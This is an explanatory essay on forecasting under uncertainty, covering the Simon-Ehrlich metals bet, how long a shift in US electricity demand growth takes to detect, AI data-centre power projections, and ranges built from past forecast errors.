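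In an extreme version, each shock disappears within a year. With the same volatility of yearly changes, the chance of an exception would be 31% over a decade and less than one in a million over a century. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average than such a model, especially for the near future.

Their data also showed the opposite tendency, in which part of one year's movement continues into the next. For aluminium, this raises the chance of an exception over ten years from 21% to about 27%.

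A series has *long memory* if such effects die away so slowly that random movements build up faster than the square root of time. Their typical size then grows as n^H, where H, the Hurst exponent, lies between 0.5 and 1. The chance of an exception becomes

Φ(−|μ| × n^(1−H) / σ)

With H at 0.75, the falling price would have a 46% chance of rising over ten years and a 44% chance over a century. The growing quantity would have a 1.3% chance of falling over ten years, more than 300 times the figure in the table. Farmer and Lafond considered long memory plausible because technology keeps changing, but a random walk with some carry-over from year to year described their forecast errors well without it. They tested forecasts no more than 20 years ahead, so their result is little evidence about forecasts a century ahead.

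### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

Simon offered to stake $10,000 that raw materials outside government control would not become more expensive in the long run. He let his opponent choose the materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and the scientists John Holdren and John Harte accepted in 1980 and chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten over ten years. Pooley and Tupy report that Simon then reduced the stake to $1,000, which annoyed the other three.

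The bet covered $200 worth of each metal at 1980 prices. Simon would pay the difference if the same amounts cost more in 1990, after adjustment for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. The contract would be void if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990.

The real price of the basket fell by 36%, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The blog Steamthing (2006) treats the payment as 1990 dollars. Consumer prices had risen by nearly 60% since 1980, so the cheque was worth about $363 in 1980 money, which matches a 36% loss on the original $1,000.

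All five metals became cheaper, but by very different amounts. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), tin and tungsten fell by more than 60% and copper by around 20%, while nickel and chromium fell only slightly and would have risen if the bet had ended a year earlier. Tin and tungsten therefore accounted for roughly two-thirds or more of the loss.

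Tin partly followed Simon's mechanism, in which high prices lead people to find new supplies and substitutes. Packaging companies switched to aluminium and plastic, and miners developed rich deposits in Brazil. But an international agreement had been propping up the price by keeping a quarter of yearly output off the market. Its council ran out of money, and between October 1985 and March 1986 the price fell by more than half. Simon treated price rises caused by cartels as exceptions, so he could hardly count all of this fall as support for his theory.

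The starting date also helped Simon. Steamthing used official prices to value the 1980 basket in other years and found that many metal prices were near a peak in 1980. In 1980 dollars, the basket was worth $643 in 1955, $1,000 in 1980 and $528 in 2005. Ehrlich would have won a bet from 1955 to 1980 by a wide margin, while Simon would have won from 1980 to 2005 and, more narrowly, over the whole 50 years.

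### Rerunning the bet

In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) imagined a new bet starting in every year from 1900. Each bet put equal sums into the same five metals, and they adjusted the results for consumer prices. In reply, Pooley and Tupy reran the bets, measuring metal prices against blue-collar pay instead. They then counted again without the bets that ended while the United States was at war.

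*Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treats the Simon-Ehrlich bet as a short sale, in which Simon profited if the metals lost value. According to *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), a post about the paper on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, they found that Ehrlich would have lost in the 1980s even with a more diversified basket, though he might have saved a few hundred dollars. They also simulated many ten-year bets. Our World in Data scored each metal separately, decade by decade.

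| Rerun | Method | Bets that Simon wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 99 ten-year bets, 1900–2008 | 38.4% |
| Kiel and colleagues | 84 bets of 25 years, 1900–2008 | 40.5% |
| Emmett and Grabowski | Simulated ten-year bets | 37% |
| Our World in Data | Each metal separately, by decade | About half |
| Pooley and Tupy | 110 ten-year bets against wages, to 2019 | 54.2% |
| Pooley and Tupy | The same without war years, 73 bets | 69.9% |

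These percentages are less precise than they look, because bets that start a year apart share nine of their ten years. The period from 1900 to 2008 contains only ten separate decades. If each man had an even chance, Ehrlich's share of ten separate bets would typically differ from 50% by about 16 percentage points, so the 61.6% that Kiel and colleagues found for him is not evidence of a rising trend.

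A single ten-year window can also change the averages. Kiel and colleagues' 2009 working paper, which used data up to 2007, put Ehrlich's average return at 10.5%. One more year of data added the bet from 1998 to 2008 and raised the average to 12.8%. If the other figures did not change, that one bet must have returned about 240%.

### Why the reruns disagree

The bet's payoff favours Ehrlich even if metal prices have no trend. If $200 worth of copper doubles in price, he gains $200, but if it halves, he loses only $100. The two outcomes are equally likely if the logarithm of the price follows a driftless random walk. If all five metals followed such walks, with a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.5 between their yearly steps, Ehrlich would win about 56% of ten-year bets, or about 69% if the steps were uncorrelated. His success in the reruns by Kiel and colleagues and by Emmett and Grabowski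 is therefore about what trendless prices would produce. The uneven payoff may also partly explain why Our World in Data, which did not combine the metals into a basket, found a roughly even split.

Emmett and Grabowski argue that Simon should have bet on as many resources as possible, so that the result would depend less on luck and more on the downward trend he expected. That works only if prices fall quickly. In the correlated example, where every metal's price falls by 1% a year, Simon would win 56% of bets on one metal but only 52% of bets on five.

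The gain also depends on how the basket is weighted. Steamthing's figures use the quantities that $200 bought in 1980, and that basket gained 56% in real terms between 1955 and 1980. A new bet made in 1955 on the original terms would have started with equal sums in each metal. That basket would have gained 97%, because more of the money would have gone into tin and tungsten, whose prices rose most.

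Pooley and Tupy measure prices in wages, which helps Simon because the time price of the basket fell by about 1.7% a year. Under the formula, if a single price fell at that rate with a volatility of 20%, Simon would win about 61% of ten-year bets on it. He won 54.2% of Pooley and Tupy's reruns, so Ehrlich won nearly half of them even though the basket's time price fell by 87% over more than a century.

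Most of that fall came from higher pay. Our World in Data found that the five metals cost about as much in real terms as in 1900. The result also depends on whose pay one uses. The working time that bought one basket in 1900 bought 7.84 baskets in 2019 for a blue-collar worker but 4.86 for an unskilled one. Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* found that an hour of blue-collar pay bought, on average, about six and a half times as much of each metal in 2022 as in 1900.

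Leaving out war years is harder to justify. The original contract had a war clause, but Simon won only about a quarter of the 37 bets removed, so leaving them out mostly removes his losses. Pooley and Tupy also count the War on Terror as a war, which excludes years in the 2000s when metal prices rose largely because China was industrialising.

The choice of price index matters less for a ten-year bet than for a comparison across a century. If the consumer price index overstated inflation by half a percentage point a year, a metal whose inflation-adjusted price seemed the same in 2015 as in 1900 would have become about 78% more expensive. Over ten years, the same error would be only about 5%, which is small compared with random price movements.

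### Real commodity prices since 1900

Five metals are a narrow sample of the resources that the two men argued about. Jacks (2013), in *From Boom to Bust*, a paper he revised in 2018, studied the real prices of 40 commodities. He separated each series into a long-run trend, swings of 20 to 70 years, and shorter booms and busts. These are his estimates of how far the trends had moved by 2015:

| Commodity | Since 1900 | Since 1950 | Since 1975 |
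|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | +60% | +173% | +49% |
| Copper | −29% | +7% | 0% |
| Nickel | −50% | +15% | −8% |
| Tin | +8% | −28% | −32% |
| Petroleum | +339% | +152% | +82% |
| Aluminium | −90% | −57% | −47% |
| Wheat | −81% | −77% | −59% |

Nickel's price trend supports Simon if measured from 1900 and Ehrlich if measured from 1950, and tin's does the reverse. The clearest division is between crops, which mostly became cheaper, and fuels, which became more expensive, while metals are mixed. Conversable Economist (2023), a blog, similarly describes metal prices over the past century as cycling around a fairly flat trend, and attributes cheaper food to higher farm productivity.

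This division helps explain a disagreement among economists. Paul Cashin and John McDermott found that real commodity prices had fallen by about 1% a year since the mid-19th century. Jacks points out that their index covered only metals and crops such as coffee and cotton, and weighted them by imports. His own index includes energy and weights each commodity by the value of its production in 1975. The latest version, in *From boom to bust* (Jacks, 2024), shows a rise of 0.28% a year from 1900 to 2023 and 0.53% a year since 1950.

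A rise of 0.28% a year is tiny compared with the volatility of most commodity prices. A price with that average rise and annual volatility of 20% would fall in 48% of decades. The estimated trend also depends on when the data end. When Jacks used data only up to 2010, near the top of a boom, he put the trend level for that year about 16% higher than when he included five more years.

Jacks dates one of the long swings from 1965 to 1996, which would place the bet in its later part, but he warns against treating these swings as regular or predictable.

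*The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) extended the comparison to 2024 with Jacks's data. Simon would also have won in 1990 with a basket of all 42 commodities then in the index, which suggests that the five metals fell partly because commodities in general did. By 2024, only copper and chromium of the five cost more in real terms than in 1980. But in a bet starting in 1900, only copper and nickel would have been cheaper by 2024. Kirchner says Simon would have been clearly ahead for the first 99 years of that bet, before demand from China raised prices.

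### What ten years could show

Suppose that in 1980 someone thought the trend in real metal prices was equally likely to be a fall of 1% a year or a rise of 1% a year. With a volatility of 20%, a price has a 56% chance of falling over ten years in the first case and a 44% chance in the second. After seeing the price fall, they should raise the probability of a falling trend from 50% to 56%. Including the size of the fall, which was 36%, gives about the same answer.

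The bet is better evidence against a steep rise, which Ehrlich did expect. If the long-run trend had been a 5% annual rise, prices would have had only a 21% chance of falling over the decade. Someone who initially thought a 5% annual rise and a 1% annual fall were equally likely should end up about 72% confident that the trend was downward.

Even that conclusion is too strong if 1980 prices were unusually high and tended to return to a trend line. Suppose prices began 50% above the line and, as in the earlier example, 95% of any gap carried over each year. Then even if the trend was rising by 1% a year, contrary to Simon's theory, prices would have had a 55% chance of falling by 1990, which would have won him the bet.

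Neither man thought that losing the bet would refute him. Econlib notes that Simon always admitted he could lose. Donella Meadows recalled in a newspaper column that after Simon won, Ehrlich compared him to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says things are going well as he passes the tenth floor. Ehrlich still expected the metals to eventually become more expensive, but he worried more about damage to the environment. His comparison is partly fair, because a price may stay low until buyers realise that a resource is nearly gone, but it also means that no ten-year fall in prices could count against him.

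A longer bet would help only a little. With a trend of 1% a year and a volatility of 20%, the bettor who is wrong about the trend would still win a 25-year bet on a single price 40% of the time. Econlib points out that if a bet runs much longer than that, one of the bettors may not live to pay.

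## Telling a temporary exception from a lasting change: electricity demand

Ten years of metal prices could not settle the argument between Simon and Ehrlich, because the yearly swings were so large compared with any plausible trend. Electricity use varies much less from year to year, so forecasters should notice a change in its growth much sooner. They have had two such changes to notice in the United States, where growth nearly stopped in the mid-2000s and resumed after 2023.

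### How long a change takes to show

Suppose average growth shifts by δ percentage points a year, and random yearly movements around the average have a standard deviation of σ points. A forecaster who knows the old average compares it with growth since the suspected shift. As in the test for a trend in a random walk, averaging n years of growth reduces the noise to σ/√n, and a difference counts as real if it is at least twice that. Setting δ equal to 2σ/√n and solving for n gives

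years to notice ≈ (2σ/δ)²

If the growth of electricity use falls by 2.5 points and σ is 2, the change takes 2.6 years to notice. If the trend in a metal price shifts by 2 points and σ is 20, it takes 400 years.

Even these figures understate the wait. After 2.6 years the forecaster has only an even chance of noticing the shift, because half the time random movements offset part of it. Reaching a 90% chance takes nearly seven years. The rule also assumes that shocks are independent, but a recession can depress growth for several years. If half of each year's deviation carries over into the next, the wait for an even chance rises from 2.6 years to about six.

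The old average is also uncertain. If it comes from m years of data, the rule becomes

1/n = (δ/2σ)² − 1/m

With ten earlier years of electricity data, it takes 3.4 years to tell a temporary exception from a lasting change. For the metal, the right-hand side is negative even with 120 earlier years of data, so no amount of new data would be enough.

The rule also cannot show whether the new growth rate will last. A five-year building boom can satisfy the rule as easily as a permanent change can, so a forecaster has to know what caused the shift.

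### The plateau in American demand

From the 1950s through the 1970s, American electricity use often grew by more than 5% a year. According to EIA's *U.S. economy and electricity demand growth are linked, but relationship is changing* (2013), growth slowed to 2–3% a year in the 1980s and 1990s and to less than 1% a year in the decade before the article.

The relationship between US electricity use and economic output changed twice. In *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP*, Koomey describes how electricity use grew faster than the economy before 1973 because the country was switching to electricity from other fuels. The two then grew at almost the same rate until the mid-1990s, when electricity use began to grow more slowly. Total energy use had begun to grow more slowly than output about two decades earlier.

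Glenn Schleede, an energy consultant, noticed the second change early. In *Is the Tie between Electricity Demand and Economic Growth Broken?*, he used data through 1999 and dated the gap to 1996 or 1997. He asked whether the economy now needed much less electricity or something was wrong with the recent figures. By the rule, a shift of 2 points with a σ of 2 takes four years to detect, so he was right to be unsure.

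By 2015 the evidence for a lasting change was much stronger. ACEEE, a group that promotes energy efficiency, reported in *US electricity use is no longer growing* (2016) that use in 2015 was nearly identical to use in 2010, although the economy had grown by 11%. In *Electricity Consumption and Economic Growth* (2015), Hirsh and Koomey told utilities to prepare for "a new reality of lower growth rates".

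In 2013, EIA attributed the slowdown partly to slower population growth, a shift away from heavy industry, and homes that already had most major appliances. New appliances also used less power. A new refrigerator, though larger, needed less than a third as much electricity as one from the late 1970s. ACEEE's *Why Is Electricity Use No Longer Growing?* found that efficiency had a statistically significant effect in homes and businesses but not in industry, and proposed repeating the analysis a few years later to see whether the decline continued.

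EIA expected that electricity demand would not rebound sharply from its plateau unless people very rapidly adopted a new electric device, and it gave electric vehicles as an example.

### Utilities that waited for a recovery

Utilities plan power plants many years ahead, so they had good reason to watch for a change in growth. Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues (2016), in *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning*, compared the plans that twelve western utilities filed in the early and mid-2000s with what happened up to 2014. All but one had overestimated growth in electricity use. These five show the range:

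| Utility | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year | Error in total use over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland General Electric | 2.6% | 0.2% | +19% |
| Public Service Company of New Mexico | 2.2% | −1.4% | +7% |
| PacifiCorp | 1.9% | 1.3% | +6% |
| Los Angeles | 0.6% | 0.0% | +6% |
| NorthWestern Energy | 0.6% | 1.2% | −2% |

On average, the twelve utilities forecast demand growth of 1.6% a year, and actual growth was zero. By the rule, a gap of that size takes about six years to notice. But the 2008 recession gave the utilities a reason to treat the slowdown as a temporary exception. Most expected the economy to recover fairly quickly, as it had after earlier recessions. They lowered their forecasts in later plans but still overestimated demand.

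*Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning*, the journal version of the study, gives overestimated economic growth as a key reason for the errors. That cannot fully explain the national plateau, because electricity use stayed flat from 2010 to 2015 while the economy grew. The utilities expected too much economic growth and probably also too much electricity use for each unit of growth, both of which would have raised their forecasts.

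The twelve utilities went through the same recession, so their errors are not twelve independent pieces of evidence. But a broader sample shows the same tendency. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) collected forecasts from 14 utilities and grid operators that cover about three-quarters of American generation. From 2009 to 2023, projections typically exceeded actual generation.

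Carvallo and colleagues found that more complex models were somewhat more accurate, and that utilities with many industrial customers tended to make larger errors. A single factory opening or closing can noticeably change a utility's total demand. They also found that how much new generating capacity utilities acquired was not closely related to changes in demand, so a bad forecast did not always lead to the wrong number of power plants.

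### Earlier alarms about computers

Computers had seemed likely to restart growth in electricity demand once before. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet used about 8% of American electricity, and that the digital economy could use half of the grid's power within a decade. Koomey's group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all office and network equipment used about 2%. *What Can History Teach Us About Energy Forecasts?* (2002), from the same laboratory, announced a later article by Koomey and others on how analysts and the media had unwittingly spread inaccurate energy figures.

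But data centres, the buildings that house servers, did grow quickly. Koomey and his co-authors report that their electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, in the United States and worldwide. If it had kept doubling every five years, it would have been six times the 2005 level by 2018. Instead, growth slowed towards 2010, and use rose little from 2010 to 2018.

Some forecasters kept expecting a steep rise. In 2015 Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler projected that data centres worldwide would use about 3,000 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2030, with a best case of about 1,100 and a worst case of about 8,000.

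Efficiency explains much of the slowdown. The electricity that data centres use equals the number of computations multiplied by the energy each one takes. After 2000, the number of computations a computer could do with a given amount of energy, at peak output, doubled about every 2.6 years. At that pace, electricity use rises only if the number of computations grows by more than 31% a year. Koomey and colleagues think the doubling of data centres' electricity use from 2000 to 2005 led the industry to concentrate on efficiency, and they see signs of the same reaction to the shortages of the AI boom. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, funded their report and has an interest in its conclusion that talk of explosive demand was exaggerated, but the record of 2010 to 2018 still supports the argument.

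### Projections since the AI boom

Data centres' electricity use is growing quickly again. According to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Use by data centres that specialise in AI rose by 50%.

The agency's projections for 2030 have hardly changed. In April 2025 it projected about 945 TWh (The Star, *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030*, 2025), and its 2026 report on AI and energy projected 950 TWh. In November 2026 it raised this to roughly 1,000 TWh in its main yearly outlook, assuming governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Demand would have to grow 15.6% a year to reach 1,000 TWh, a little less than it grew in 2025. All three projections are below Andrae and Edler's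 best case.

Three similar projections from one agency within two years are weak evidence that the projections are accurate. The agency says investment has boomed, but shortages of memory chips, electrical equipment and grid connections have made faster growth before 2030 less likely. It says use could be higher after 2030, once companies have eased those shortages.

Projections for the United States vary more. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects data centres' share of American electricity to rise from 4.4% in 2023 to between 6.7% and 12% in 2028. Maksimov (2026), in *Information Is Power*, uses this range to argue that operators should disclose more data. The highest projection by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, would put the share at about 8% in 2030, well below the top of Berkeley's range for two years earlier. But Koomey and colleagues calculated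 the 8% for a scenario in which other uses of electricity also grow strongly.

The range is so wide because data centres' electricity use depends on the amount of AI work and the energy used per task, and changes in the two nearly offset each other. The International Energy Agency reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least 90% a year. But some newer tasks, such as making videos or running AI agents, take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Suppose the amount of AI work, measured in tasks of a fixed kind, grows tenfold each year. If the energy per task falls to a ninth of its previous level each year, electricity use grows by about 70% in five years. If it falls only to an eighth each year, electricity use triples over the same period, and if it falls to an eleventh, electricity use drops by more than a third. Nobody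 can estimate either quantity precisely enough to rule out any of these outcomes.

### Requests that nobody builds

Local utilities often forecast demand from developers' requests for grid connections. The Associated Press reported that some utilities expected to need two or three times more electricity within a few years, and that regulators wondered whether to trust those forecasts (Levy, 2025).

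Developers often ask several utilities about prices and incentives before choosing a site. If five utilities each count the same one-gigawatt project, their combined forecasts include five gigawatts of demand, of which at most one will appear. London Economics International (2025), a consultancy, concluded that this practice makes forecasts too high.

Requests for electricity in Ohio fell sharply after the state's largest utility, AEP Ohio, began to charge for a place in its queue. AEP (2025) told the regional grid operator in September that the queue contained 38 GW of requests. Only 13 GW remained once developers had to pay a non-refundable fee for a study. When they had to sign contracts with financial commitments, the total fell to about 5.7 GW, about 85% below the original figure, according to Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

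AEP presents this as proof that the new rules filter out speculative projects. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members pay for part of the grid, says AEP's figures were inflated from the start. Staff at the state's utility regulator found that AEP had counted some data centre growth twice, according to Scioto Post's *PUCO Staff Confirms AEP Overstated Load Forecasts*.

The queue greatly exaggerated the growth in demand, but the remaining 5.7 GW is still large. Peak demand from AEP's Ohio customers has been between 8 and 10.5 GW in recent years, so the signed contracts alone could raise the peak by more than half.

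Even a signed contract overstates electricity use at first, because data centres often ask for a larger connection than they need and fill up gradually. Suppose developers request 10 GW, build half of it and use an average of 60% of what they build. They would use 26 TWh a year, but a forecast that assumed all 10 GW ran nonstop would be 88 TWh. Forecasters can estimate both fractions from completed projects. According to RMI, a clean-energy research group, regulators now recommend checking old forecasts against outcomes, among other tools.

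Large projects also make total demand harder to predict. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 GW. Running nonstop, they would use 438 TWh a year, about 85% of the global increase the International Energy Agency projects by 2030. When so much depends on 93 sites and the few companies that finance them, errors do not cancel out as they do across a million households.

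### Lasting change or temporary surge

American electricity use did not grow from 2018 to 2023. It then grew by 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected growth of close to 2% in 2026. Koomey, who compiled the figures up to 2025, warns that one or two years are not a trend.

The detection rule supports his caution. With a σ of 2, a shift in annual growth from zero to 2.25% takes about three years to detect if the old average is known with certainty. It takes almost nine years if the old average is estimated from only the five flat years, and four if the plateau is treated as 15 years of zero growth. Utilities raised their forecasts without waiting for such evidence. In the sample that Koomey and colleagues collected, the 2023 forecasts projected growth of about 2.4% a year until 2033, much more than earlier forecasts had, even though national electricity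 use was lower in 2023 than in 2022.

The case for a lasting change rests on more than AI. IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that American demand will grow by close to 2% a year until 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade. It also projects that electric vehicles, air conditioners and heat pumps will add to demand worldwide, alongside data centres. The American figures offer some support for this. If data centres had followed the top of Berkeley's range while everything else stayed flat, total use would have grown by only about 1.7% a year. Actual growth was faster, so other uses must have grown too, though unusual weather may account for part of their growth.

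The case for a temporary surge rests on what happened after 2005 and on how data centres are funded. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on investment in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected another 75% in 2026. Companies can no longer pay for data centres from their own funds, so the agency warns that growth will be sensitive to investors' mood. A fall in share prices could stop many projects before they are built. Better chips and software could also slow the growth of electricity use while the use of AI keeps rising, as happened with other computing in the 2010s.

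Both sides could be partly right, because growth can be temporary while the higher level of use lasts. Suppose use grows by 2% a year for five years and then levels off. It stays 10% higher for as long as the new machines run, so building power plants to serve them was not a mistake. But a planner who had extended the 2% growth for 25 years would have overestimated electricity use at the end of that period by 49%.

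Demand growth would seem more likely to last if electricity use outside data centres kept rising through a year without extreme weather, or if data centres stayed busy after investment slowed. A growing gap between signed contracts and metered use would suggest a temporary surge, and so would flat electricity use at data centres whose computing work was still increasing.

A slowdown in data centres' electricity use would be noticeable much sooner in their own figures than in national totals. Suppose data centres use 5% of a country's electricity and their growth drops from 15% to 3% a year. If their growth has a σ of 6 points, the change takes about a year to notice in their figures. The same drop lowers national growth by only 0.6 points, which would take about 44 years to notice with a σ of 2 points. But ARI, the advocacy group that published Maksimov's paper, points out that American data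 centre operators do not have to report their electricity use in any standard form.

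## What forecasters can offer instead of a single projected line

Planners have to decide on power stations long before anyone can tell whether growth in demand will last. A single line to 2050 doesn't show them how wrong it may be. Forecasters can instead publish a range based on their own past errors or on how the quantity has changed in the past. They can also help planners find options that depend less on accurate forecasts.

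A range based on past errors is useful only if future errors are about as large, and a range based on past movements is useful only if the quantity keeps moving in the same way. Planners who doubt both assumptions have more reason to look for decisions that work in many possible futures.

### Turning past errors into a range

Two statisticians, Williams and Goodman, published the method of building a range from past errors in 1971. Meteorologists use it to draw the "cone of uncertainty" around a hurricane's likely track. Kaack and colleagues apply it to energy projections in roughly these steps:

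1. Collect a forecaster's old projections and the actual values.
2. Calculate the errors and group them by horizon, so that ten-year errors stay separate from two-year ones. Use percentages for quantities and logarithms for prices.
3. Fit a distribution to the errors at each horizon. A simple choice is a normal distribution with an average of zero and the same standard deviation as the errors.
4. Place this distribution around the new projection.
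5. Test the method by building ranges from the early part of the record and scoring them on later outcomes.

Suppose a ministry's nine past projections of energy use ten years ahead had errors of −9%, −5%, −5%, +1%, +5%, +5%, +11%, +11% and +13%. Their standard deviation is 8%. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, which here means errors between −13.2% and +13.2%. The ministry now projects 120 units. Since an error is measured relative to the actual value,

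actual value = projection / (1 + error)

The 90% range is therefore 120/1.132 to 120/0.868, or 106 to 138 units. Nine errors give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and allowing for this widens the range to about 104 to 141.

The errors also average +3%, so the ministry's projections have tended to be too high. A forecaster who expected this bias to continue would lower the centre of the range from 120 to 116.5.

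### How well these ranges performed

Scoring a range is harder than scoring a single figure, because a very wide range would always contain the outcome. Kaack and colleagues used a score that also penalises width. It is the average distance between the outcome and a value drawn at random from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two values drawn at random from the forecast. Lower scores are better. For a single-figure forecast, the score is the absolute error.

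For example, suppose an agency publishes low, central and high cases of 114, 120 and 126, and a rival publishes a normal distribution with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 10. If the outcome is 120, the agency scores 1.3 and the rival 2.3, where lower is better. If the outcome is 140, the agency scores 17.3 and the rival 14.5. A narrow forecast therefore scores better than a wide one when the outcome is near its centre, but worse when the outcome is far from it.

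Kaack and colleagues tested methods for putting ranges around EIA's projections of 18 American energy quantities, using its outlooks from 2003 to 2014 and mainly horizons of two to nine years. A normal distribution based on past errors scored significantly better than EIA's own scenarios for all 18. The scenarios were a weak benchmark, because on average only 14% of outcomes fell between the highest and the lowest. But the best method for each quantity still scored better in nearly every case when the researchers interpreted the scenarios more generously, as covering only one standard deviation.

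Finding the right centre for the range was harder, since persistence forecasts beat EIA's central case for 10 of the 18 quantities. A straight line through the last seven years of data did significantly better than the central case for eight quantities, although the researchers had picked seven years because it worked best in the test period. Correcting for past bias improved the projections of only two quantities, coal production and household energy use.

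Kaack and colleagues calculated standard deviations from outlooks since 1982, which show how wide a realistic range would have to be. The last column applies them to a projection of 100 for ten years ahead.

| Quantity | Standard deviation, 2 years ahead | Standard deviation, 10 years ahead | 90% range around 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 2.3% | 8.0% | 88 to 115 |
| Total energy use | 2.8% | 9.8% | 86 to 119 |
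| Coal use | 6.2% | 19.0% | 76 to 145 |
| Real price of natural gas | a factor of 1.4 | a factor of 2.1 | 30 to 330 |
| Real price of oil | a factor of 1.4 | a factor of 2.4 | 24 to 415 |

A planner can use the range for electricity sales. The range for oil is so wide that it is mainly a reason to avoid any plan that needs a particular oil price.

### When past errors mislead

Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, prove that with a long enough record, ranges built from a model's past errors contain the outcome as often as they should, even if the model is wrong. The main condition is that the process behind the data is stationary. The forecaster can then correct for a biased model by shifting the range by the model's average past error. This correction usually failed for EIA's projections, which supports Kaack and colleagues' doubts that the errors are stationary,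 though a small sample could also explain the failure.

The record of past errors is short. In simulations by Lee and Scholtes, ranges for up to ten steps ahead were fairly reliable with more than 120 observations. Kaack and colleagues had 31 errors for the shortest horizons, 19 for 12 years ahead and one for 21 years ahead. Nobody can estimate a standard deviation from one error, so forecasters have to extend the pattern from shorter horizons to get a 25-year range.

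A forecast range can also be wrong because it assumes the wrong shape for the distribution of errors. Agovic (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting*, applied the same methods to EIA's monthly forecasts from 2004 to 2024, which look up to two years ahead. Ranges based on the actual distribution of past errors generally scored better than those based on normal distributions, which understated the chance of extreme price spikes. Using the actual distribution worked better for the monthly forecasts than for the yearly outlooks, possibly because monthly forecasts supply many more past errors.

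### A random walk with drift

A forecaster without a record of past errors can use the quantity's own history. Kaack and colleagues tried a simple version of this, a normal distribution based on how much each quantity had changed over past periods of the same length. It scored best for oil prices and petroleum use, and second best for eight other quantities.

Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift to forecast the costs of technologies. They estimate the drift μ as the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost over the last m years. For a cost n years ahead,

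expected logarithm = present logarithm + μ × n

standard deviation = σ × √(n + n²/m)

where σ is the volatility. The n covers the random steps, and the n²/m covers uncertainty about the drift. An average of m yearly changes has a typical error of σ/√m, and the forecast repeats that error every year, so after n years it has grown to n × σ/√m. Squaring this gives σ² × n²/m, which adds to the variance of the random steps.

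Over long horizons, uncertainty about the drift can matter more than future shocks. With a volatility of 2%, random steps alone give a standard deviation of 10% after 25 years. Including the error in the estimated drift raises this to 12% if the estimate uses 50 years of data, 14% if it uses 25 years, and 19% if it uses ten.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by forecasting up to 20 years ahead from each past year, using only the six most recent years of costs at that point. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility to compare steady technologies with erratic ones.

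The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice what a plain random walk would give. Letting part of one year's change carry over into the next removed most of the gap. At horizons beyond about 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this well.

The carry-over greatly changes the odds of rare outcomes. Solar panels had become about 10% cheaper each year, with a volatility of 15%. Using 33 yearly changes up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Without the carry-over, the same calculation gives about 1%.

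Under Wright's law, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its total past production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on this law were only slightly more accurate than forecasts based on time alone. The two usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) combined Wright's law with a random walk to forecast the cost of wind turbines. The forecasts tended to be too high, but the difference from an ideal model was not statistically significant.

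Farmer and Lafond selected technologies that were steadily improving, so these tests support the method for technologies of that kind. Their forecasts were also more accurate when they used more years of data, up to 16, as one would expect if each technology's drift stayed roughly constant. But the drift of American energy use changed, and the price of coal had no detectable drift over 150 years. For resources, the formula's range is therefore the narrowest a forecaster should consider, and the possibility of a structural break widens it.

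Forecasters can combine several methods instead of picking one. In the comparison of utility forecasts that Craig and colleagues cite, combinations of methods were more accurate than any other time-series technique, probably because their biases partly cancelled out.

### Scenarios and how people misread them

A scenario describes one possible future, with or without numbers. In the 1960s a group at Shell under Pierre Wack described the company as floating down a river of oil, where smooth water stood for steady growth and rapids for technical, economic or political trouble. The most important danger they identified was the growing market power of a few oil-producing countries. Craig and colleagues report that the exercise made managers alert to surprises and helped Shell respond to the 1973 embargo, although nobody there had known whether or when one would come. But this is one famous success,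 and companies have little reason to publicise scenarios that did not help.

A small set of scenarios can also make the future look more certain than it is. The Breakthrough Institute points out that each scenario bundles several assumptions, whose effects may offset one another. Suppose better harvests and less meat would each cut the farmland needed by 20%, while more biofuels and organic farming would each raise it by 25%. If one scenario combines better harvests with more biofuels, and another combines organic farming with less meat, farmland stays the same in both. But better harvests with less meat would reduce it by 36%, and organic farming with more biofuels would increase it by 56%.

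The main objection to scenarios without probabilities is that readers supply their own. Someone who took EIA's highest and lowest cases as the limits of what could happen would have been wrong about six times in seven. EIA intends the cases to show how much the result depends on particular assumptions, not to mark limits. Each case usually changes only one or a few assumptions, so together they cover a narrower range than the possible outcomes.

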